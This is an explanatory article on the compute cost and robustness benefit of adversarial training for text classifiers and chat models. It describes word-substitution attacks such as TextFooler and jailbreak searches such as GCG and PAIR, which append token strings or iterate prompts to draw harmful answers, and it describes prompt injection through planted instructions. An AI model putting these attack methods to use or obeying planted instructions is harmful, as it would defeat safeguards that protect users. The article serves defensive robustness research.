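# Adversarial training of language models: the cost of generating examples and the robustness gained

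## What adversarial training asks of a language model

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more robust. Developers build inputs that make the model fail, then train the model on them, usually together with ordinary data. The method developed in image recognition, and researchers later applied it to language models, the neural networks that process and write text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existing approaches for language models as computationally demanding and difficult to scale. Most of the computation goes into building the inputs.

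An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model fails on it, even though a person would judge it the same way as the original. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, labels "The opening drags, but the final hour is superb" positive with 88% confidence. Someone then replaces "superb" with "terrific". A reader takes both words as praise, but the classifier labels the new version negative with 57% confidence.

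In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) changed a classifier's prediction for a scathing review from negative to positive by replacing words, such as "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters". Their search fooled the classifier on 97% of the reviews they tried and changed about 15% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Some swaps do change the meaning slightly. In an example from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), the prediction for a glowing review goes from 93% positive to 58% negative after changes that include replacing "masterful" with "proficient". "Proficient" is fainter praise, but the altered review is still clearly not negative.

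### A search inside a training run

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels, and later work has kept the form. Let x be an input, y its correct label, and f_θ the model with its adjustable weights θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Training then looks for

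min over θ of E [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is a change to the input, T(x) is the set of changes open to the attacker, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part, the maximum, holds the model fixed and looks for the change that raises the loss most, which is simply an attack on the model. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss under that worst change comes down. If T(x) contains nothing except "no change", the formula reduces to ordinary training.

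Training on adversarial examples changes the model's weights, and the change to a text that was worst before an update may be harmless after it. The search therefore has to run again on the updated model, either before every update or at set intervals. This repeated search is called the inner loop. Alzantot and colleagues tried doing without it. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews once, against a finished classifier, and trained a new model from scratch with those reviews added. The new model classified nearly all of the 1,000 correctly but resisted new attacks no better than the original. Because 1,000 examples are few beside 25,000 ordinary reviews, the experiment does not rule out training on examples generated only once, but it shows that a model can learn the examples without learning to resist the attack.

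### Gradients and passes

Researchers measure the computation in the inner loop by counting passes. A forward pass runs the model once on an input and gives the output and the loss. A backward pass works back from the loss through the network to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each number involved. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change them in the direction that lowers the loss, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input in the direction that raises the loss. For an image, one backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

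The standard inner loop for images is projected gradient descent, which repeats one small step:

δ ← Π [ δ + α · sign(∇ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) ]

Here ∇ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings δ back inside T(x) if the step has left it. (The steps increase the loss; "descent" in the method's name refers to the negative of the loss.) For example, in a grey image with pixel values from 0 to 255, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8, a limit called the perturbation radius and written ε. With a step size of 3 and a gradient that stays positive, a pixel that starts at 120 goes to 123, then 126, then 129, and the projection puts it back at 128. All the other pixels move in the same passes. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, and the weight update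 takes one more of each, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

### Why the inner part is easy for images and hard for words

Generating adversarial examples was at first a bottleneck for image models too. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), training on them had been impractical because each example needed a compute-intensive optimisation. Goodfellow et al. replaced the optimisation with a single step along the sign of the gradient and recomputed the examples against the current model throughout training. A digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test examples were generated with the same one-step method used in training.

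Mądry and colleagues then checked whether a few gradient steps find anything close to the worst case. They restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around single images, and the loss ended at nearly the same value each time. An isolated point with much higher loss could still exist, but a gradient method would be unlikely to reach it. Even with the inner problem tractable, the trained networks still failed often. They kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

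The search is this easy for two reasons. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a small step along the gradient produces another valid image. People also do not notice small changes spread over many pixels, so every image within the radius still counts as the same picture. Text has neither property. No word lies halfway between "superb" and "terrific", and Alzantot and colleagues point out that a reader can see every change of wording and that replacing a single word can drastically alter the meaning.

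A language model first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word for film reviews. Everything after the table is continuous, so a backward pass gives a gradient for the embeddings. For a word such as "superb", the gradient is the direction in which changing the embedding raises the loss fastest. But a step in that direction ends at a point that doesn't match any row in the table. To get back to text, the attacker has to move to a real row, which is often far away, and the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the starting point. The attacker therefore has to try candidate words and check the model's output for each.

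A text of N words, each with M possible replacements, has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For 20 words with eight synonyms each, that is about 12 billion billion. An attacker who can append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has roughly 10^90 options. Practical searches try only a tiny fraction of these options, but they are still slow. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) puts the computation needed to train with such a search at more than 10,000 times that needed to train without it.

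### Keeping a label and refusing a request

The contents of T(x) and the definition of failure depend on the kind of model. A text classifier has one correct label per input, and the attacker may make only limited changes to that input. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, let their search replace at most 20% of the words in a review, and only with near-synonyms. The classifier is robust if its label stays the same under all such changes.

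Developers want a chat model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the prompt. An adversarial example is then any prompt that draws out a response the model should refuse to give, and it need not resemble an innocent original. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for chat models, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) contrast this problem, which covers all possible inputs, with robustness to bounded changes that preserve meaning. They think adversarial training makes a classifier's output smoother around each input, but restricts which outputs a chat model can produce at all. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the chat problem harder to define, solve and evaluate, because nobody has a formal definition of harm or a meaningful bound on the attacker. They also note that the small-perturbation problem for images remains largely unsolved after a decade,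 even though its goal and bound are clear.

Chat models that handle email or browse the web also face prompt injection, in which the user is honest but an attacker plants an instruction in a document that the model will process. Gong and colleagues split the input into a trusted command and untrusted data, and the attacker can write only in the data. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful when the model carries out the planted task. That task may look harmless, such as recommending one product in place of another, so the defender has to prevent a much wider range of outputs than a list of forbidden topics would cover.

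The training loss changes accordingly. For a classifier, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. For a chat model, the inner loop usually aims at a particular harmful answer and looks for the δ that makes this answer most likely. The outer part then lowers

−log p(safe answer | attacked prompt) + log p(harmful answer | attacked prompt)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The first term pulls the model toward a refusal and the second pushes it away from the harmful text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this form and add cut-offs, so that training does not drive either term too far. Without a cut-off the second term could fall forever, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Mazeika and colleagues write the second term slightly differently and add a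 third that rewards good answers to ordinary requests, without which a model can satisfy the loss by refusing everything. Against prompt injection, Chen and colleagues train the model to prefer the answer to the user's own instruction over the answer to the planted one.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a classifier with a clean accuracy of 89% on short film reviews. Its accuracy fell to 18% when TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, altered the reviews, so the attack succeeded on about four in five of those the model had labelled correctly.

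Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a chat model's response is harmful. The judge in HarmBench matched human labels 93% of the time. Rando and colleagues warn that many judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Researchers who run several attacks may also report a worst-case attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which at least one attack succeeds. Chat models have no single equivalent of clean accuracy, so researchers use benchmarks of general ability and count over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

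An attack can also have a low success rate because its search failed, even if the model is no more robust. Raina and colleagues rescaled the output scores of the classifier just described so that it reported almost total confidence in every prediction. This left its labels, and therefore its clean accuracy, unchanged. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18% to 54%, because the search uses small shifts in confidence to choose its next word and could no longer detect them. Undoing the rescaling removed most of the apparent gain.

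Embedding-level adversarial training avoids searching for text. It shifts the embeddings by gradient steps within a radius ε and never turns the result back into words. Its benefit can be compared with that of text-level adversarial training, which uses real text, by computing a retained share. This is the fall in attack success from embedding-level training divided by the fall from text-level training, on the same model and attack. For example, if an attack succeeds 80% of the time on an undefended model, 20% after text-level training and 35% after embedding-level training, the falls are 60 and 45 percentage points, and the retained share is 45/60, or 75%. A value above 100% means that embedding-level training reduced attack success more. The ratio becomes erratic when text-level training itself achieves little, and it leaves out any loss of clean accuracy or rise in over-refusal. The attack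 success rates must also be measured with the same response length, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the length a tester allows can by itself change the rate by up to 30%.

Embedding-level adversarial training replaces the search for adversarial text with a few gradient steps, and there is reason to expect that it retains only a small share of the robustness against real text that the search would provide. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced embedding perturbations for text classifiers, used them to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not propose them as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embeddings. However, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives, for a much simplified model, a bound on the error under attacks on the original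 input, and the bound tightens as the radius used in embedding-level training grows. That result cannot settle how much robustness real classifiers and chat models retain.

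## Why searching for adversarial text is slow

TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, is one of the faster ways to fool a text classifier, but it needs more than a thousand forward passes to alter one ordinary film review. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for an attacker who can see only the model's predictions and confidence scores, not its weights or gradients. Each text the attacker submits requires one forward pass, which papers on these attacks call a query.

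### One attack, stage by stage

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks on text, divides an attack into a goal, a way of changing the text, constraints on the result and a search method. TextFooler's goal is a wrong label, and it replaces words with near-synonyms under constraints on grammar and meaning. The search method determines which words to replace and in what order, and it is the part of the attack that requires passes through the classifier.

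The classifier in the earlier example labels the sentence "The opening drags, but the final hour is superb" positive with 88% confidence. TextFooler first measures how much each word matters by deleting one word at a time and running the classifier on what remains. The confidence might fall to 86% without "hour" and to 52% without "superb". This step takes ten passes through the classifier, one for each of the nine words and one for the intact sentence. TextFooler then sorts the words by the size of the drop and sets aside function words such as "the", because replacing them would break the grammar.

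The next stage proposes replacements for the top-ranked word, here "superb", without running the classifier. TextFooler looks up the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings built to place synonyms close together, and drops any whose similarity score is too low. A part-of-speech tagger then removes any that are not adjectives.

TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and checks the meaning with a second neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder. The encoder converts the original and altered sentences into two lists of numbers, and TextFooler rejects the candidate if the lists are too far apart. It then runs the classifier once for each surviving candidate. If one or more of them change the label, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to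 the next word in the ranking.

The number of classifier passes is therefore

1 + N + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

where N is the number of words in the text, k is the number of words TextFooler works through before it stops, and c₁ to c_k are the numbers of candidates that survive the filters for each of those words. If eight candidates survive for "superb" and one of them is "terrific", which changes the label, the attack takes 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 passes. If TextFooler has to work through three words with eight candidates each, it takes 34.

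Real attacks take more queries. Against BERT, a widely used language model that Jin and colleagues had trained as a classifier, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words. Only about 21 of these were used to rank the words, and the rest were used to test candidate replacements. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, which averaged 215 words, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries.

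The ranking requires extra passes, but it makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on the altered short reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The check on meaning makes the search longer because the encoder rejects some replacements that would have lowered the classifier's confidence faster. Without the check, the average fell from 166 queries to 131 on the short reviews and from 1,134 to 884 on the long ones. The rejected replacements tend to distort the meaning, so removing the check shortens the search but would produce more texts that a person would no longer judge the same way.

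### Why searches rely on shortcuts

Trying every combination of replacements would find the worst case, but a text of N words with M synonyms each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, that is about 6.7 × 10^20 versions. At 1,000 passes a second, testing them all would take about 21 billion years.

The number is far smaller if the attacker may change at most three words:

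20 × 10 + 190 × 10² + 1,140 × 10³ = 1,159,200

There are 20, 190 and 1,140 ways to choose one, two and three words out of 20, respectively. At the same speed, testing every version with up to three changes takes about 19 minutes. That might be acceptable for attacking a single sentence, but 20,000 training sentences would take almost nine months. Even this limited search is impractical for longer texts. A 215-word review with ten synonyms per word has about 1.6 billion versions with up to three changes, and TextFooler changed about 13 words per review when it attacked BERT on IMDB.

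Attackers therefore use heuristics, which test only combinations that look promising. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them under identical rules about which replacements were allowed. The simplest is a greedy search, which tries every synonym of every word, keeps the best replacement and then repeats this on the words it has not yet changed. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, the first round takes 200 passes, the second 190, and a search that runs to the end takes 2,100. TextFooler ranks the words first, so it tries each word's synonyms only once. It needs 21 passes for the ranking and at most 200 for the synonyms. If the text doubles to 40 words, the maximum rises to 8,200 passes for the greedy search but only 441 for the ranked one.

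Other heuristics explore more widely. Beam search works like greedy search but carries several of the best texts from each round into the next. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines parts of the more successful ones and makes more random changes. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, and in each round it evaluates every one-word change to every text. With a population of 60, the size Yoo and colleagues used, a text of 20 words with ten synonyms each could need 12,000 passes in one round. The search may run for 20 rounds, so a single example can take tens of thousands of passes.

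The table gives their results for BERT on reviews from the business-rating site Yelp, with synonyms from a database of word meanings called HowNet.

| Search | Growth in queries with text length | Average queries per successful attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | Linear | 364 | 91.9% |
| Greedy | Quadratic | 3,668 | 93.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | None, for a fixed number of rounds | 11,015 | 89.3% |
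| Beam search, keeping eight texts | Quadratic | 19,810 | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm optimisation | Linear, with a large multiplier | 62,346 | 96.6% |

Particle swarm optimisation used about 170 times as many queries as the ranked search and raised the success rate by less than five percentage points. The gain was larger when the rules on synonyms were stricter and adversarial examples were harder to find. Under the strictest rules in the study, the ranked search succeeded on 33.7% of the Yelp reviews with 189 queries per success, while particle swarm optimisation succeeded on 47.2% with 20,279. A failed search therefore does not show that a text has no adversarial version. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a faster search may be better for adversarial training even if it succeeds less often, because training needs so many examples.

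### What a training run costs

The time spent on searching during a training run is the product of four factors:

search time = refreshes × examples attacked × passes per example × time per pass

A refresh is one round of generating examples against the current version of the model. Yoo and Qi measured the last two factors together when they ran TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT as the target. The run took 17,268 seconds, or about 17.3 seconds per review. If each review needed the 1,134 queries that Jin and colleagues found for IMDB, each query took about 15 milliseconds, including the sentence encoder and other overheads.

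Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews. At 17.268 seconds per review, attacking each one once with TextFooler would take 345,360 seconds, or about 96 hours. Their training schedule includes three rounds with adversarial examples, so attacking the full set before each round would take about 12 days. Their own method takes less time because it uses a faster attack on a fraction of the reviews.

The estimate of 96 hours assumes that the training reviews take as long to attack as the 1,000 in the timing test, and that the attacks run on the same hardware with no further parallel processing. It also assumes that attacks take equally long throughout training, which is probably optimistic, since a more robust model takes longer to fool. It leaves out the time for updating the weights. Attacks on different reviews are independent, so four machines could finish in a day, though the total computation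 would be the same.

Counting passes makes the comparison less dependent on hardware. Ordinary training on 20,000 reviews takes one forward and one backward pass per review, or 40,000 passes for each round through the data. A ten-step gradient search like those used for images would add 400,000 passes, and TextFooler would add about 22.7 million.

The time per pass can vary enough to change which of two searches is faster. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, timed several attacks as they generated 200 adversarial examples from news articles. Against a small convolutional network, a greedy search took 276 seconds and a search that weights each word by its importance took 122. Against an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word, the greedy search took 643 seconds and the weighted search took 28,203. At that speed, generating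 new examples once for all 120,000 training articles would take 196 days. Query counts alone would not have shown this reversal, and a saving measured on one classifier may not carry over to another.

### Long texts, failed searches and stale examples

Longer texts take more queries to attack because they have more words to rank and replace. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 60 queries on sentence pairs where the attacked sentence had about eight words, and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Each query also takes more computation on a longer text, so total computation grows faster than the number of queries.

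Failed searches use up passes without producing an example. TextFooler fails only after it has worked through every eligible word, so a failure usually takes longer than a success on the same text. In the TextAttack guide's worked example, an attack that alters individual characters failed on 29 of the 157 short reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. When a search fails during training, Yoo and Qi skip that review and draw another from the training set. If only one search in three succeeds, as in the strict Yelp test above, each adversarial example takes about three searches on average. That number rises as training makes the model more robust, because a larger share of searches fail.

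The additional models that check grammar and meaning take up memory as well as time. According to Yoo and Qi, the Universal Sentence Encoder can occupy up to 9 GB on a graphics processor (GPU). Training also needs a lot of GPU memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results stored during the forward pass. Yoo and Qi found that the attack and the training could not share one GPU, so they generate all the examples for a round in advance. Researchers working on images usually generate them just before each weight update.

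Generating examples in advance does not reduce the number of searches if every text still gets one attack per round, and the examples go out of date as the round proceeds.

Testing a classifier on old adversarial examples can greatly overstate its robustness. Yoo and Qi tested an adversarially trained classifier on 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on IMDB, and it labelled 94% of them correctly. It cannot simply have memorised TextFooler's output, because its adversarial training had used a different attack that needs less computation. But when they ran TextFooler again, against the adversarially trained classifier, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

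Researchers can avoid repeating the search by using static examples, which they generate once and never replace. Jin and colleagues took adversarial versions of training texts that had fooled BERT, added them to the training data and trained BERT again from scratch. Under a new TextFooler attack, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that such gains stay small because training needs many examples made against the current weights, and the available searches are too slow to supply them. Jin and colleagues did not compare their results with a run that used refreshed examples, so their experiment does not show whether the examples were too few or out of date, though fixing either problem would require more searching.

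### Searching for prompts against chat models

An attacker looking for a prompt that makes a chat model misbehave has no original label to preserve, so the search needs no synonym table or sentence encoder. However, the attacker can choose from the whole vocabulary at every position. The BERT classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked also has only 110 million weights, whereas the chat models in the experiments below mostly have about 7 billion, so a pass over the same number of tokens takes roughly 60 times as much computation.

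The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds a usually unreadable string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string step by step to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. At each step, it uses gradients from one backward pass to choose which tokens to try. As with word substitutions, the gradient is only a rough guide, so each step also has to run the model on hundreds of altered strings and compare the results.

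According to Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a full search takes 513,000 model evaluations, or 500 steps with 513 evaluations per step on each of two models. They estimate that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, for which one to five gradient computations can be enough.

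Jain and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to train on prompts from this search. Instead, they took prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers and mixed them, with refusals, into the training data. Further training on this mixture barely helped against the token search, whose success rate fell from 96% to 95%. The model was a weak starting point, since it gave harmful answers to 95% of the requests even without an attack. The training reduced that figure to 89%.

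A slow search also protects the defender to some extent, because an attacker on a limited budget may give up. Jain and colleagues proposed measuring defences by how much computation an attacker needs to break them. But an attacker may need only one working prompt, while a developer who trains against the attack needs many and must keep updating them as the model changes.

By 2024 a single GCG search against a 7-billion-parameter model still took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, as Mazeika and colleagues reported. Their training method, R2D2, avoids a full search by keeping a pool of prompts and improving some of them by five steps before each update. Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes that this takes for one prompt:

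5 × 513 = 2,565 forward passes
5 × 1 = 5 backward passes

Each step tests 512 altered strings and uses one more forward pass. The total of 2,570 passes is about 1% of the number in a 500-step search on one model. It is still more than twice the number of queries TextFooler needs for a 215-word review, and each pass runs through a far larger model.

The time an update takes also depends on how many prompts it contains. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 32 adversarial prompts per update in the published R2D2 code. At 20 minutes each, full searches for 32 prompts would take almost 11 hours on one A100. With the shortened search, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds, or about 26 minutes, for one update. Adversarial training on token-level prompts thus became feasible, but only with searches much shorter than a determined attacker would run.

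A second language model can also write adversarial prompts. In PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), an attacking model proposes a prompt, receives the target's response and revises the prompt. The resulting prompts are readable, and the method does not need the target's gradients. PAIR found successful prompts within several dozen queries, while GCG needed orders of magnitude more. PAIR succeeded on 50% of the harmful requests against two GPT models of the time and on 73% against Gemini, but it did poorly against Llama-2 and the Claude models. GCG did no better on Llama-2, with a success rate of 2%.

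The gap in computation between GCG and PAIR is smaller than the gap in queries. GCG scores a candidate string with one forward pass, which gives the probability of a fixed answer. Each PAIR query makes the target model write a full response, which takes a forward pass for every token. The attacking model also writes each new prompt token by token. Thirty attempts with 150-token responses would take 4,500 generation steps in the target alone, although each step takes less computation than a pass over a full prompt because the model can reuse its earlier computations.

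PAIR's prompts also cover different weaknesses from GCG's. Mazeika and colleagues found that training on GCG prompts improved robustness less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, and suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack. Each additional kind would need its own search, which developers would have to repeat whenever they refreshed the examples.

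## Cheaper ways to train on adversarial text

Researchers have found ways to reduce each of the four factors in search time (the number of refreshes, the number of examples attacked, the passes per example and the time per pass) while still training on real text. These methods usually produce weaker examples than a full search does, so they are only worth using if the model still becomes robust to stronger attacks than it trained on.

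### Choosing substitutions with the gradient

TextFooler runs the classifier once for every replacement it tests, but a gradient can estimate the effect of all the replacements together. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, applied this to a classifier that processes news articles character by character. Each character enters the classifier as a list of zeros with a single one, and the position of the one identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b moves the one from position a to position b, so the estimated rise in the loss L is

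∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries of the list at those two positions. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement in the article. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, there are 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements. Testing each one would take 13,800 forward passes, while HotFlip ranks them all after two passes. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction for a sentence about Soweto's 100th birthday from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%.

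The estimate becomes less reliable as changes accumulate, so the full attack recomputes the gradient after each replacement and uses a beam search that keeps the ten best versions. To generate training examples with much less computation, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once per article and replaced the 20% of characters with the highest estimates all at once. Training on these examples reduced the success rate of the full attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%. The error rate on unaltered articles also fell, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to training with a weaker attack than the one used in testing.

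They also tried perturbing the character embeddings, following Miyato and colleagues, which reduced the attack's success rate by 10.7 percentage points, to 87.4%. That is about 37% of the 28.8-point reduction from text-level training. This is an early result for a character-level model, and the text-level training had an advantage because it used the same kind of change as the test attack.

The method does not carry over easily to words. A reader can usually recover a misspelt word, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms with the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two replacements on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

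The Fast Gradient Projection Method, which Wang and colleagues designed for words, starts from a fixed list of synonyms for each word and uses the gradient to choose among them. The estimated rise in the loss from a replacement is

(e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two words and ∇L is the gradient at the original word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "superb" at (0.9, 0.3), "terrific" at (0.7, 0.6) and "excellent" at (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient at "superb" were (−1, 2). The estimate for "terrific" is (−0.2)(−1) + (0.3)(2) = 0.8, and for "excellent" it is (−0.1)(−1) + (−0.1)(2) = −0.1. The attack would therefore choose "terrific". Because it considers only real words, it never has to convert an arbitrary point back into text.

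Each round compares every synonym of every word in this way, makes the best replacement and runs the classifier on the result. If the label has not changed, the attack computes a new gradient and starts another round. For a text of 20 words with ten synonyms each, a greedy search needs 200 passes to choose its first replacement, while the gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass.

Wang and colleagues' gradient method generated 200 adversarial news articles in 8 seconds against their convolutional network and 29 seconds against their LSTM, compared with 276 and 643 seconds for the greedy search. At 29 seconds per 200, attacking all 120,000 training articles once would take 4.8 hours, compared with 4.5 days for the greedy search and 196 days for the slowest search mentioned earlier. The gradient method was also a stronger attack than the greedy search on both networks. It reduced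 the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 31.0%, compared with 35.0% for the greedy search and 26.5% for a far slower genetic algorithm.

This speed let them generate new examples against the current weights throughout training. The convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 30.0% to 75.0%, and to 88.0% when they added a loss term that penalises differences between the network's output scores for the original and altered texts. Accuracy on the full set of unaltered test articles fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%.

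The results with the added term call for some caution because Wang and colleagues tested robustness on only 200 articles, with attacks that use closely related synonyms. Most of these attacks guide their search by small changes in the output scores, which the added term suppresses. Part of the extra gain may therefore come from failed searches, as it did for the classifier that Raina and colleagues rescaled.

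### A2T: a faster attack on fewer examples

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), modifies TextFooler to reduce three of the four factors. TextFooler ranks words by deletion, which takes 216 passes for a 215-word review. A2T instead ranks each word by the size of the gradient at its embedding (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries), which takes one forward and one backward pass. Unlike the Fast Gradient Projection Method, A2T uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace first, and it still runs the classifier to test each synonym.

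When Yoo and Qi changed only the ranking, the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. Jin and colleagues' query counts suggest a smaller saving, since ranking used only about a fifth of TextFooler's queries in their experiments. The two groups may have used different settings, so ranking may not have taken the same share of the time in both.

Yoo and Qi then replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to check meaning, with a version of DistilBERT, a smaller language model. The replacement needs about a tenth of the memory and fewer operations per check. They also looked up each word's nearest synonyms in advance. Together with the faster ranking, these changes cut the time to 5,988 seconds, or about six seconds per review.

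A2T also attacks fewer examples. It first trains on ordinary text for one epoch (one pass through the data). Before each of the next three epochs, it shuffles the training set, generates adversarial examples equal to 20% of the set's size and adds them to the ordinary data. Yoo and Qi tried shares from zero to 100% on IMDB, and 20% gave the most robust model. They concluded that the exact share matters little, so a small one is better.

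The combined saving over attacking every review with TextFooler is

(17,268 / 5,988) × (1 / 0.20) ≈ 2.9 × 5 ≈ 14

For 20,000 IMDB reviews and three rounds, the search time falls from about 12 days to 20 hours.

This calculation assumes 4,000 searches per round, but A2T's target is 4,000 successful examples, so each failed search is replaced with another. Its attack succeeds on 42.9% of reviews against an ordinary BERT classifier, so 4,000 examples would take about 9,300 searches, or 15.5 hours, and the saving for the round would be about sixfold. Once training has reduced the success rate to 12.7%, even attacking all 20,000 reviews would produce only about 2,500 examples. The saving is then about threefold and comes entirely from the faster attack. These success rates come from test reviews and may differ on training reviews.

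The table shows results for BERT before and after A2T training. The first three result columns give attack success rates. Particle swarm optimisation is the slow search described earlier, and it takes its synonyms from a different source.

| Data | A2T's own attack | TextFooler | Particle swarm optimisation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 16.5% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
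| Short film reviews | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 85.4% → 85.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

The training worked well against A2T's own attack and barely reduced clean accuracy. It worked much less well against TextFooler, which still succeeded on two-thirds of the IMDB reviews and more than 90% of the short reviews and sentence pairs. On Yelp, there is no sign that training protected BERT from TextFooler. The attack's success rate rose by two percentage points, though a change that small could be chance in a test of 1,000 reviews. For RoBERTa, a related model, the rate on Yelp fell from 74.5% to 68.7%.

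One likely reason is that A2T allows fewer replacements than TextFooler. Yoo and Qi set strict limits to keep the altered texts close in meaning to the originals, which is also why the classifier without adversarial training resisted A2T better than TextFooler. Training on A2T examples therefore leaves out many of the replacements that TextFooler may use.

Some of the gain on IMDB also came from the extra data, regardless of whether it was adversarial. When Yoo and Qi added reviews translated into German and back, the success rate of A2T's attack fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. A2T training reduced it further, to 12.7%, but comparing that only with the original classifier overstates how much the search contributed.

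A faster way to generate examples can also harm the model if it changes the meaning of the text. In a variant of A2T, Yoo and Qi let BERT propose words that fit the surrounding sentence, without requiring them to be synonyms. Clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, to 93.1% on IMDB, and TextFooler's success rate on IMDB rose to 88.2%. A word can fit a sentence but reverse its meaning, and training on that example then teaches the model the wrong label.

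### Random replacements and repeated searches

Developers can also skip the search and replace words at random with permitted synonyms, which takes no passes through the classifier being trained. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) added several random versions of each text to the training data. They compared this with adversarial examples generated once against a finished classifier, and with examples generated anew at every training step.

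Robust accuracy here is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which neither of two attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes, finds an adversarial version. The attacks were TextFooler and a best-first search, which can return to an earlier version of the text when its current line of changes stops working. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB.

| Examples added to training | Robust accuracy | Training time, relative to ordinary training |
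|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 |
| Eight random versions of each text | 60.9% | 8 |
| TextFooler, generated once | 49.0% | 56 |
| Best-first search, generated once | 54.3% | 60 |
| TextFooler, refreshed at every step | 67.4% | 58 |
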